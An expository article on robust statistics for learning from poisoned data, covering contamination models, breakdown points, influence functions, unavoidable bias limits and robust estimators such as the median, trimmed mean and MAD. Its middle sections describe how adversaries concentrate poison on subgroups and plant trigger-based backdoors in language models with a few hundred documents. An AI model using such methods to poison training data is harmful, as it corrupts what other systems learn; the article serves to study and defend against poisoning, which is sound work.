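# Robust Statistics for Learning from Poisoned Data

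## Poisoned data and how estimators are judged

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when part of the data does not come from the process under study. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, describes the goal as procedures that remain reliable and reasonably efficient under small deviations from an assumed model. Such deviations often have innocent causes, such as a broken instrument or a wrong guess about the shape of a distribution. They can also be deliberate, as in data poisoning, where someone adds, changes or removes training data to alter what a learner learns.

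Spam filtering is a well-documented case of data poisoning. Gmail's filter learns partly from users who mark messages as "not spam", and some of those users are spammers. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These false reports shift the learned boundary between good and bad mail in the spammers' favour. *Spam or ham?*, a study of four months of voting data from a large web mail provider, describes bots that take over ordinary people's accounts and cast "not spam" votes from them, so that the addresses sending the spam stay in use for longer.

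*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens after deployment, when the attacker alters an input so that the model produces a wrong output. A spammer who hides a list of reputable web domains in a message to get it past the filter is practising evasion, because the message doesn't change the filter. In practice the stages overlap, because many systems keep learning after release. Gmail's filter did, and so did Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and that Microsoft shut down in less than a day.

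Poisoning is harder to distinguish from honest measurement error in the data. On 15 April 2026 the temperature reading at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris jumped from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A faulty sensor could cause such a jump, but the airport's readings also settled bets on the day's highest temperature. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that one user of the betting platform Polymarket won $20,000 that day by betting on 22 °C. A similar spike had led to a payout nine days earlier. The national weather service filed a complaint for tampering. A poisoner can choose the value and timing of a false reading for their effect, which a faulty instrument cannot do, and a daily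 maximum is an easy target because a single reading can set it.

Any learner that builds a world model is exposed in the same way. The term broadly covers any estimate, made from data, of how the world is or behaves, such as an average temperature or a spam filter's boundary between good and bad mail. In planning, it has the narrower meaning of a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Large language models learn from text that almost anyone can publish, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes how some activists now post misleading material in the hope of spoiling future models.

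### Bias, variance and the size of the sample

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess about some fixed quantity. Its variance measures how much the guess varies from one sample to the next, and its bias is the difference between the average guess over many samples and the true value. The expected squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so an estimator with very little variance can still be badly wrong if its bias is large.

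If observations are uncorrupted and independent, each with standard deviation σ, the mean of n of them has standard deviation σ/√n. Making the mean ten times as precise therefore takes a hundred times as much data. For σ = 1, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.1 with 100 observations and 0.01 with 10,000.

Poison mostly adds bias, and extra data does not remove it if the same share of the extra data is poisoned. Suppose the clean data have a standard deviation of 1, and an adversary replaces one observation in every hundred with a value 10 units above the true mean. The sample mean is then about 0.1 too high on average, whatever the sample size. With 100 observations, the standard error is also about 0.1, so the shift is hard to detect. With 10,000, the shift is ten times the standard error, and the usual margin of error is too small to cover the true mean. Error that remains however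 much data the learner collects is called asymptotic bias.

### What the adversary may see and do

The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of the data that the adversary controls. Statisticians call the honest points inliers and the adversary's points outliers, though outliers need not look unusual, since a careful adversary may place all of them among the honest values. Adversaries with the same ε can differ a good deal in power. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, classify adversaries by whether they see the honest data before acting and whether they may add points, remove points, or both.

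Huber contamination, named after Peter Huber, is the mildest of the standard models. Each observation comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution Q, chosen in advance by the adversary, with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. The adversary may design Q to target a particular estimator, but does not see the sample and cannot remove clean points from it.

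A stronger adversary may swap P for any distribution within ε of it in total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d(P, P′) = max over events A of |P(A) − P′(A)|

A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 55% of the time are 0.05 apart in total variation distance. This distance is also the smallest share of probability that must be moved to turn P into P′, so it is a natural measure of tampering. Every Huber mixture lies within ε of P, because it changes the probability of an event A by ε|Q(A) − P(A)|, which is at most ε. But not every distribution within ε of P is a Huber mixture. A Huber mixture keeps at least a share 1 − ε of the honest probability of every event, while an adversary who works in total variation can reduce the probability of an event from ε to zero. Suppose a product has a defect that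 affects 2% of buyers. A seller who can only post fake reviews can dilute the complaints, but one who can also get 2% of the reviews deleted can remove the complaints entirely.

Under strong contamination, the adversary inspects all n honest points, then removes up to εn of them and puts any values in their place. The learner receives the altered sample without knowing which points changed. Unlike the total variation adversary, this one can exploit chance features of the particular sample. For example, if the honest points happen to run high, the adversary can push the sample higher still. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, call this the adaptive adversary. They treat it as stronger than a "stochastic" adversary, similar to Huber's, who replaces randomly chosen points with draws from a distribution fixed beforehand.

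The stronger models suit poisoning because a poisoner can often read the honest data first, since reviews, forum posts and web pages are public. Not every poisoner has the full freedom of strong contamination (the Gmail spammers could add votes but could not delete other people's), so a guarantee against it may be more cautious than a given case needs. But a method that withstands the strong adversary also withstands the weaker ones, and any error that is unavoidable under Huber contamination is also unavoidable under strong contamination. Diakonikolas and Kane design algorithms for the strong adversary and show that an error of order ε remains even under Huber contamination.

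In all of these models ε is an assumption. The learner cannot in general read it off the data, since well-placed outliers resemble inliers.

### Four ways to judge an estimator

The temperature readings 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 °C have a mean and a median (the middle value) of 18. If someone changes the 20 to 520, the mean rises to 118 and the median stays at 18.

The breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. An adversary can do this to the mean by corrupting one reading, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which falls to zero as the sample grows. Doing the same to the median requires corrupting three readings out of five, or about half of a large sample. No reasonable estimator can have a breakdown point above one half, because once most of the points are the adversary's, the learner cannot tell which group is genuine.

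Few poisoners need to send an estimate to infinity. A spammer gains as soon as the filter's boundary moves past his own messages. For this reason, Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, consider the usual measure too pessimistic and ask how many observations an adversary must change to shift the estimate by a chosen amount η. In the five readings, one replacement can move the median by 1 degree (changing the 16 to 30 makes the middle value 19). Two replacements can move it by 2 degrees, and any larger shift takes three. The threshold breakdown point of the median is therefore 1/5 for η = 1, 2/5 for η = 2, and the classical 3/5 for larger shifts. For the mean, it is 1/5 for a shift of any size.

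The influence function gives the effect of a tiny amount of contamination placed at a given value x. Treat the estimator as a function T of the whole distribution F, mix in a share t of data that all sit at x, and find the change in T per unit of t as t shrinks to zero:

IF(x) = limit as t → 0 of [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t

Here δₓ is the distribution that always yields x. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) uses this definition and notes that the function gives a linear approximation to the bias under small contamination. For the mean, IF(x) = x − μ, where μ is the true mean, so a point's influence grows without limit as it moves away from μ. For the median, the influence has a constant size, 1/(2f(m)), where f(m) is the density of the data at the median m, and only its direction depends on x. On normal data with standard deviation 1, that size is about 1.25. This limit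 protects the median, since a point a thousand units from the centre moves it no more than a point two units away. However, a point less than about 1.25 units from the centre moves the median more than it moves the mean.

Worst-case bias, or maxbias, is the largest asymptotic bias that an adversary with a given ε can cause. It describes how an estimator behaves between a trace of contamination and total failure. For the mean, it is infinite at any ε above zero. For the median under Huber contamination, the adversary's best strategy is to put all the outliers far out on one side, say above. The median then moves up to the value m at which (1 − ε)F(m) = 1/2. On normal data, the shift is 0.066 standard deviations at ε = 5%, 0.14 at 10% and 0.97 at 40%, and it becomes infinite at 50%. An adversary who can also remove honest points from the lower side can shift the median by 0.126 standard deviations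 at 5%, nearly twice as much.

The influence function becomes a less accurate guide to bias as contamination grows. Its linear approximation gives a shift of 1.25ε, which is 0.063 at 5%, very near the Huber figure, but only 0.50 at 40%, about half the actual shift. The breakdown point is the contamination level at which the worst-case bias becomes infinite. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) extends this link between bias and breakdown to finite levels of error.

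Relative efficiency concerns clean data, and measures what a learner pays for protection when no adversary turns up. It is the variance of the best estimator on clean data divided by the variance of the estimator in question. On normal data the mean is the best estimator and has efficiency 1, while the median has about 0.64. (Usage varies: *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) applies the word "efficiency" to how little an estimator's performance suffers under contamination.)

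On clean data, the median's error is larger than the mean's by only a constant factor, since it still shrinks as 1/√n. When a fraction ε of normally distributed data is contaminated, Iverson and colleagues give the median's error as at most of order ε + 1/√n. Ignoring constants, the sampling term 1/√n drops below the contamination term ε once n passes 1/ε². For ε = 1%, that is 10,000 observations. Past that point, a learner gains more from lowering ε than from collecting more data of the same quality.

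### Where the ideas came from

Most of this vocabulary predates concern about poisoned training data. In 1960 John Tukey studied samples from a mixture of two normal distributions, one wider than the other, and found that a small share from the wider one could eliminate the standard estimators' advantage. Huber generalised the mixture in 1964 and looked for the estimator with the best worst-case performance. Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point and the influence function in his 1968 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, and developed the latter further in a 1974 paper. The field mainly studied how to estimate a single quantity, and *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics* (Huber, 1972) centred its review on estimates of location, meaning the middle of a distribution.

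The problem arose separately in computer security. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, to 2006. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

Before 2016, statisticians knew how to estimate a mean robustly in many dimensions, but only with methods too slow to run. Tukey's extension of the median tolerates outliers well but is NP-hard to compute in general, so no known algorithm computes it in reasonable time as the number of dimensions grows. In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart, and separately Lai, Rao and Vempala, gave the first fast algorithms for robustly estimating means and covariances in high dimensions. The error of the six-author group's estimators depended on ε and did not grow with the number of dimensions. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*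 (Kamath, 2024) surveys later work, including extensions to heavy-tailed data and to estimators that protect the privacy of the people in a dataset.

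## How an adversary biases an estimate, and the error no method can remove

The crudest way to bias a mean is to insert one enormous value, but this attack is easy to catch. In a sample of 1,000 measurements, raising the mean by 5 standard deviations requires a single value 5,000 standard deviations too high. Uncorrupted normal data fall more than 5 standard deviations from their mean less than once in a million draws, so a range check would discard the value.

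A careful adversary uses more points and keeps them plausible. Loh notes that if the honest data have mean zero, then under Huber contamination the mean of the observed data is ε times the mean of the poison. So if 5% of the points are 3 standard deviations above the true mean, the sample mean rises by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 standard deviations. None of these points looks wrong by itself, since a thousand honest normal observations usually include two or three at least that far from the centre.

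The common safeguard of discarding any point more than 3 sample standard deviations from the sample mean fails here, because the poison also shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. The 5% of points at 3 raise the sample standard deviation from 1 to about 1.17, which leaves them only 2.4 sample standard deviations from the new mean. They would still pass the check at a distance of 4.2 from the true mean. If the adversary controls 10% of the data and puts all of it at one value, the check never removes those points, however far away they are, because the sample standard deviation grows with their distance. Loh describes this effect as outliers "masking" each other.

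The poisoned points are easier to spot as a group than individually. In a sample of 1,000, fifty of them share the value 3, while only one or two honest points would be expected above 3. A learner who knows that the honest data are normal could see the bump in a histogram. The adversary can respond by spreading the points out until the whole sample has a natural shape, but the amount of bias it can hide this way has a precise limit.

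### Two truths behind one dataset

Suppose a learner wants to know how often a coin lands heads, but sees only reports of tosses, some of them fake. If the coin is fair, 1,000 honest tosses give about 500 heads and 500 tails, and an adversary who adds 50 fake heads makes the totals 550 and 500. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, honest tosses give about 550 heads and 450 tails, and 50 fake tails again make the totals 550 and 500. The adversary controls 50 of the 1,050 reports (4.8%) in both cases, and no analysis of the reports can determine which coin produced them.

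The same construction works for any two distributions P₁ and P₂. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves it roughly as follows, with d for the total variation distance between the two:

1. Draw both density curves on the same axes. The area under whichever curve is lower at each point is 1 − d, and the area under whichever is higher is 1 + d.
2. Take the higher curve everywhere and divide it by 1 + d, so that its area becomes 1. The result is a new distribution, Z.
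3. To turn P₁ into Z, add poison only where P₂ has the higher curve. To turn P₂ into Z, add poison only where P₁ has the higher curve. In both cases the poison makes up a share d/(1 + d) of Z.
4. An adversary with contamination fraction ε can afford this if d/(1 + d) ≤ ε, which is the same condition as d ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

When the condition holds, the learner may receive draws from Z whether the truth is P₁ or P₂, so any estimator behaves identically in the two cases. If the true means differ by g, no single answer can be closer than g/2 to both, so the estimator's average error is at least g/2 in one of the cases. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* extends the argument to quantities other than the mean. The largest gap between two candidates that satisfy the condition is called the modulus of continuity, and it limits every estimator's accuracy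 however large the sample.

For normal data with standard deviation 1, the limit has an exact formula. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. Two normal distributions whose means differ by g are 2Φ(g/2) − 1 apart in total variation, and setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

g/2 = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

At ε = 0.05 the permitted distance is 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526. The two means can then be about 0.132 apart, so every estimator errs by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases. This lower bound has the same formula as the median's worst-case bias under Huber contamination, so the median attains it.

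The poison that achieves this consists mostly of ordinary-looking values. If the two candidate means are −0.066 and +0.066 and the true mean is −0.066, the adversary puts all the poison above zero, with about half of it within 1.2 standard deviations of zero and only about 1% beyond 3. This attack moves the sample mean by 0.066, less than half as much as the cluster at 3 did. But a better estimator could resist much of that cluster's effect, while no estimator can reliably undo this attack. The limit applies to the worst possible poison, so a clumsy adversary may well do less damage.

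According to *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, an adversary who can delete data as well as add it can make any two distributions within 2ε of each other indistinguishable by turning either one into their average. For normal data and ε = 5%, the unavoidable error rises to 0.126. An adversary who can only delete 5% of the honest data can still force an error of 0.063, nearly as much as one who can only add data. These calculations treat the poison as a change to the distribution, while a strong adversary changes a particular sample. University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) connects the two by showing that if two distributions are ε apart, an adversary who alters slightly more than a share ε of the points can almost always make a sample from one pass for a sample from the other.

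Candidates that are further apart can be separated. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, analyse a test for two distributions more than 2ε apart. The learner finds the event whose probability differs most between the candidates, measures how often it occurs in the data, and picks the candidate whose probability for that event is closer to the observed frequency. Poisoned points can change that frequency by at most their share of the data, so with enough data the test picks the right candidate. For two distributions 0.2 apart and ε = 5%, their bound on the chance of error drops below 1% at about 1,200 observations. The learner doesn't need to know ε to run the test.

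At ε = ½ the threshold ε/(1 − ε) reaches 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions. This is another way to see why no breakdown point can exceed one half.

### Why more data does not help

At ε = 5%, an adversary can force a bias of 0.066 on data with standard deviation 1, which exceeds ordinary sampling error after a few hundred observations. On clean data, the standard error falls to 0.066 at about 230 observations for the mean and about 360 for the median. By 10,000 observations, the bias is more than six times the standard error of the mean. With only 1% of the data poisoned, the bias exceeds the mean's standard error after about 6,200 observations.

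With more observations from the same channel, the learner can estimate Z more precisely, but both candidate truths remain possible even if the learner knows Z perfectly. More data helps if it lowers ε. Suppose a learner has 10,000 observations, 5% of them poisoned, and adds 10,000 clean ones from a source the adversary cannot reach. The contamination fraction falls to 2.5%, and the unavoidable error falls from 0.066 to 0.032.

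A larger dataset must also be cleaner for a learner to get the usual precision from it. Poison leaves that precision intact only while ε stays below roughly 1/√n, so the tolerable share of poisoned data drops from 1% of 10,000 observations to 0.1% of a million.

### How the limit depends on the honest data

All these figures assume normal data with a known standard deviation. Under weaker assumptions, the adversary can add more bias without being detected. The table gives the order of the asymptotic bias that remains under the best possible estimator, as reported in *Introduction to Robust Statistics* and *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025). The numbers omit constant factors, so they show how the classes compare but not the exact error in each.

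| Assumption about the honest data | Order of the bias | At ε = 1% | At ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ε | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Symmetric, including some heavy-tailed distributions | ε | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Sub-Gaussian (tails no heavier than a normal distribution's) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.087 |
| Log-concave (tails fall at least exponentially) | ε log(1/ε) | 0.046 | 0.150 |
| Finite variance | √ε | 0.100 | 0.224 |
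| Finite moment of order 1 + r only, with r between 0 and 1 | ε^(r/(1+r)) | 0.215 for r = ½ | 0.368 for r = ½ |
| None | unlimited | – | – |

A moment of order k is the average of |X − μ|ᵏ, the distance from the mean raised to the power k. The variance is the moment of order 2. Data with a finite moment of order 1.5 but no finite variance produce extreme values so often that the sample variance does not converge to a finite value as the sample grows.

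An insurance example shows where the √ε comes from. An insurer's records show no claim on 99% of policies and a €10,000 claim on each of the remaining 1%. If the claims are genuine, the average cost is €100 per policy. If they are all fraudulent, the true average is zero. An insurer who allows for fraud on 1% of policies cannot tell from these records which case holds, so any estimate is at least €50 off in one of them. The *Lecture 2* notes use the same construction in standardised form. One distribution puts all its probability at zero, and the other moves a share ε of that probability to 1/√ε. The second distribution has a mean of √ε and a variance just below 1.

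The other rows follow from similar arithmetic. A share ε of poison at distance h from the centre moves the mean by εh. To pass as honest, the poison must sit where a share ε of honest data could plausibly lie. If the moment of order k is at most 1, then εhᵏ can be at most 1, so h can reach ε^(−1/k) and the shift can reach ε^(1−1/k). With k = 1 + r this is the ε^(r/(1+r)) in the table, and *On robustness and local differential privacy* (2022) derives its lower bound from a two-point distribution of this kind. Under sub-Gaussian tails, h can only be of order √log(1/ε), and under log-concave tails, log(1/ε). Heavier tails let the adversary place poison farther out because distant values are more likely in honest data.

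The error for normal data lacks the extra factor of √log(1/ε) because assuming normality fixes the whole shape of the distribution. A learner who knows the middle of a normal distribution also knows its tails, so the adversary cannot make a false tail look real. Symmetry helps for a related reason. De Juan and Mazuelas obtain an error of order ε for a class of symmetric distributions that includes heavy-tailed ones such as Student's t, because the centre of a symmetric distribution is its mean regardless of its tails. The adversary can therefore cause the extra error only when the learner has to allow for a long tail on just one side.

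An adversary can also bias the mean by cutting off the distribution's tail. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) considers an adversary who lowers every value in the top ε/2 of the distribution to the cut-off point. The altered sample looks exactly like an unaltered sample from a distribution with a shorter tail. At ε = 5%, lowering the top 2.5% of values reduces the mean of normal data by only 0.009 standard deviations. The reduction is 0.049, about five times as much, for a Pareto distribution with index 2.5 (a long-tailed shape often used for incomes). A mean that depends heavily on a few large values is easy to bias because the adversary only has to change those values.

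Without any assumption about the clean distribution, the error has no limit. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a distribution in which one value x, which is also the mean, has probability ε and every other individual value has probability zero. On clean data, the mean is easy to find because the first value to appear twice must be x. But an adversary can delete every copy of x, which leaves no information about the mean.

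The choice of assumption therefore matters in practice. To keep the bias near 0.01 standard deviations, a learner with normal data can tolerate about 1% poison, while one who can assume only a finite variance can tolerate about one point in 10,000. With heavy-tailed data, the error also reaches its limit after fewer observations. De Juan and Mazuelas put this point for the finite-variance class at about log(2/δ)/ε observations, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. If δ and ε are both 5%, that is about 74 observations. The assumption is also hard to check, because the evidence for or against a heavy tail lies among the extreme values, where a little poison can distort it most.

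### Poison aimed at one subject

So far ε has been the corrupted share of all the data, which is a poor guide to the possible error when a learner draws different conclusions from different parts of a dataset. All of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). But a Wikipedia article may be a large part of what the corpus contains on many narrow subjects.

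Take a collection of one million documents, 500 of which concern a rare subject. An adversary who adds 250 documents on that subject controls 0.025% of the collection but a third of what it holds on the subject. If m honest documents deal with a subject and the adversary adds k more, the local share of contamination is

ε_local = k / (m + k)

The same quantity follows from the overall contamination fraction ε and the share s of honest documents that deal with the subject, provided that all the poison goes there:

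ε_local = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)s)

When s is small, even a tiny ε can produce a large local share. An adversary who could also delete 250 of the honest documents would control half of those remaining, and no one could then tell from the data alone what is true. An adversary who can only add documents needs 500, or 0.05% of the collection, to reach one half.

Suppose each document on the subject reports a measurement of some quantity, and the honest measurements are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. If a third of those documents are poisoned, the unavoidable error is 0.67. Calculating it from the overall poisoned share of 0.025% would give about 0.0003, which is too small by a factor of roughly two thousand.

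An adversary can also do more harm by concentrating the poison when the target is a single point on a curve. Chen and colleagues show that contamination adds a squared error of order ε² when estimating a whole density curve. For the height of the curve at one chosen point, *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (2017) shows a larger squared error, of order ε^(2β/(β+1)), where β measures how smooth the true curve is. The adversary puts all the poison in a window of width h around the point, which raises the apparent density there by about ε/h. A narrower window gives a taller peak, but a smooth curve can plausibly rise by only about hᵝ within that width. The adversary does the most harm at the width where ε/h equals hᵝ. With β = 1, the unsquared error is of order √ε, so 1% poison can cause an error of order 0.1 at that point, compared with 0.01 for the whole curve.

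In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on trained classifiers. They picked a subgroup of the data, such as a cluster of similar images, and added examples that resembled it but carried a wrong label. They measured the amount of poison relative to the subgroup, so one poisoned point for every two honest ones makes the subgroup one-third poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adding 126 poisoned images to a training set of 25,000 (about 0.5%) caused a 74% error rate in one subgroup, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. They also proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can protect models that decide from nearby examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers.

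The damage depends on more than the local share, because many models also learn about a subgroup from the rest of the data, which can protect it. In one test, Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model that classified faces by gender, adding as many poisoned points as a subgroup had honest ones. The error rate rose by 40 percentage points in the worst-hit subgroup but by only about 9 on average across the ten worst-hit. A subject with no honest data has no such protection. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase or pattern, called the trigger. Hardly any honest document contains the trigger, so the local share there is close to 1. This may help explain why 250 poisoned documents sufficed for every model size tested in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

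In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the best learner needs n clean examples to get a particular prediction right, no defence on a training set of size N can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples. They proved this for several kinds of problem, against an adversary who knows the honest distribution and can both add and remove examples. One is pure memorisation, where the answer for one input reveals nothing about any other. If a million examples are spread evenly over 2,000 unrelated inputs, each input has about 500 examples, so poisoning on the order of 500 examples, or 0.05% of the data, is enough to defeat any defence on one input. If the learner can already sort the inputs perfectly into ten classes and only has to learn each class's label, the threshold rises to the order of 10%. This higher threshold assumes that the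 sorting method is perfect, but an adversary could have corrupted it by poisoning the data it was learned from.

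## Robust estimators for a single quantity

Suppose ten instruments measure the same quantity. Nine give uncorrupted readings of 9.2, 9.5, 9.7, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3, 10.5 and 10.8, which average 10, and an adversary controls the tenth. The mean of all ten is 10.4 if the tenth reading is 14, and 109 if it is 1,000. The estimators below all stay close to 10 in both cases because they limit the influence of a distant reading. They differ in how they limit it and in how they fail.

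### The median

The median of ten readings is the average of the fifth and sixth in order of size. Here they are 10.0 and 10.1, so the median is 10.05 whether the poisoned reading is 14 or 1,000. Without the poisoned reading, it would be 10.0. A false high reading moves the median half a step up the sorted list no matter how high it is, which is why the median's influence function has a constant size. Adversaries need to control five of the ten readings to move the median as far as they like.

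Under Huber contamination, the adversary does the most harm by putting all the poison far out on one side, as the first section explained. The median then moves until the honest data below it make up half of the whole sample. For honest data that are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this happens where (1 − ε)Φ(b₀) = 1/2, so the worst-case bias is

b₀ = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε)))

This is also the smallest worst-case bias that any estimator can have on normal data, as the two-truths argument of the previous section showed. Huber proved it in 1964 by a slightly different route, which Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, outlines. The adversary gives the contaminated data the density

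f₊(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for x ≤ b₀, and (1 − ε)φ(x − 2b₀) for x > b₀

where φ is the standard normal density. The right half of this curve mirrors the left half, so the curve is symmetric about b₀. It never drops below (1 − ε)φ(x), so an adversary can produce it by adding poison alone. The mirror-image attack gives a curve f₋ of the same shape, centred on −b₀. Now take any estimator that moves with the data, meaning that adding 5 to every reading adds 5 to the estimate. Its answers for f₊ and f₋ must differ by 2b₀. The honest data have their centre at zero in both cases, so at least one answer is wrong by b₀ or more.

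The median's bias stays moderate until ε is very close to one half. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the order of the median's error as ε for contamination up to one fifth, and as √log(1/(1 − 2ε)) for contamination between one fifth and one half. The exact formula gives a bias of 2.06 standard deviations at ε = 49% and 2.88 at 49.9%.

These results depend on symmetry. *A note on bias robustness of the median* (Chen, 1998) extends Huber's result to every symmetric distribution with a single peak and proves that it can fail without symmetry. A more basic problem is that the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, their median is 0.69 even without any poison. In the insurer's records from the previous section, where 99% of policies have no claim, the median cost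 is zero whether or not the claims are genuine.

The median is also imprecise on clean data. Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, consider its efficiency too low for some applications, which is a reason to look for estimators between the median and the mean.

### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean discards the k smallest and the k largest readings and averages the rest. With the readings sorted as X₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₙ₎, it is

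(X₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + X₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / (n − 2k)

With k = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and with the largest possible k it is the median.

Trimming one reading at each end of the example removes 9.2 and the poison, and leaves an average of 10.1. An error of 0.1 remains because 10.8, which would have been trimmed if all the readings were honest, stays in the average when the poison is trimmed instead. A false reading's influence therefore grows with its distance up to the trimming point and is constant beyond it.

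The trimmed mean's breakdown point equals the share trimmed at each end. If the adversary also changes 10.8 to 1,000, one of the two false readings remains after trimming and the estimate rises to 133.75, while the median is still 10.05. Trimming more than the expected share of poison reduces the bias. On normal data with ε = 5%, the worst-case bias is 0.113 standard deviations when the learner trims 5% at each end, 0.089 at 10% and 0.072 at 25%, compared with 0.066 for the median.

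Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, analyse the estimator under strong contamination. They set

k = ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈log(4/δ)⌉

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, and the brackets round down and up. For 1,000 readings with ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this removes 10 + 5 = 15 readings at each end. With this k, the error is the smallest possible up to a constant factor, both for data with finite variance and for data with heavier tails. Oliveira and colleagues know of no other estimator for a single quantity with this property. Their rule needs ε as an input, and they leave open whether a learner could do without it.

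Lugosi and Mendelson use a variant that clips extreme values to a cut-off instead of discarding them. In the example, clipping would change 9.2 to 9.5 and the poison to 10.8, for a mean of 10.11. Their version also splits the sample. One half sets the two cut-offs, and the estimate is the average of the other half after clipping. The honest values in the second half are then independent of the cut-offs, which makes the error easier to bound. If each half has N readings, the share clipped at each end is

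8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N

For N = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the formula gives 8.5% at ε = 1% and about 40% at ε = 5%. It is more useful as a proof that a certain accuracy is attainable than as a practical recipe.

The proof shows that this accuracy comes from clipping, after which a share ε of poison can move the average by at most ε times the distance between the cut-offs. That distance is small enough for the bias to match the limits given earlier for both finite-variance and sub-Gaussian data, and the learner doesn't need to know which class applies. The learner can run the method with only an upper bound on ε, but the guarantee then depends on that bound instead of the true ε.

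Skewed data also bias the trimmed mean, because the points trimmed from the long tail lie farther from the mean than those trimmed from the short one. Trimming 10% at each end of the exponential waiting times gives 0.83 instead of the true mean of 1, even without an adversary. A smaller k reduces this error but also lowers the breakdown point.

### Measuring the spread

Many methods treat a reading differently if it is far from the rest, so they need a measure of the usual spread. The standard deviation is a poor choice because poison inflates it. In the example, it is 0.50 for the nine honest readings, 1.35 when the tenth is 14, and 313 when the tenth is 1,000.

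A "three sigma" rule, which discards readings more than three standard deviations from the mean, therefore removes neither false reading. The 14 lies 2.67 standard deviations above the mean of the ten readings, and the 1,000 lies 2.85 above. According to the website Statistics By Jim, no reading in a sample of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For n = 10 this limit is 2.85, so the rule can never remove a reading from a sample of ten. Larger samples raise the limit for a single outlier, but a group of outliers can still mask one another, as in the previous section.

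A rule that catches the worst reading may still miss most of the bad ones. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, give an invented sample of twenty measurements, nineteen between 7.36 and 7.92 and one at 17.64. In their example, an investigation finds that a wrong instrument setting spoiled four of the measurements, three of which look ordinary. They recommend tracing the cause of an outlier because it may reveal other bad readings that no test on the values would find.

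The median absolute deviation (MAD) is a more robust measure of spread. It is the median distance of the readings from their own median:

1. The median of the ten readings is 10.05.
2. The distances from it, in order, are 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.75, 0.85 and the distance of the poison.
3. The median of these distances is 0.40.
4. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a standard deviation on normal data, and gives 0.59.

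The answer is the same whether the reading is 14 or 1,000. Like the median, the MAD has a breakdown point of about one half. On normally distributed data, replacing 5% of the points with distant poison raises the MAD by only about 6%. Measured from the median in units of 0.59, the reading of 14 is 6.7 units away and the reading of 1,000 is about 1,670. A common rule flags any reading more than 3.5 units away, so it would flag both.

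If more than half the readings are identical, as can happen with rounded data, the MAD is zero and every other reading seems infinitely far from the median. Even a better measure of spread can't expose a poisoned reading with a plausible value. For example, a false reading of 11.2 would be only 1.9 units from the median.

### Huber's M-estimator

The mean is the value T that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Huber's estimator uses squares for nearby readings and absolute distances for remote ones. It belongs to a family called M-estimators, which minimise the sum of some function ρ of the scaled distances t = (xᵢ − T)/s, where s is a measure of spread. Huber's choice is

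ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| ≤ k, and k|t| − k²/2 if |t| > k

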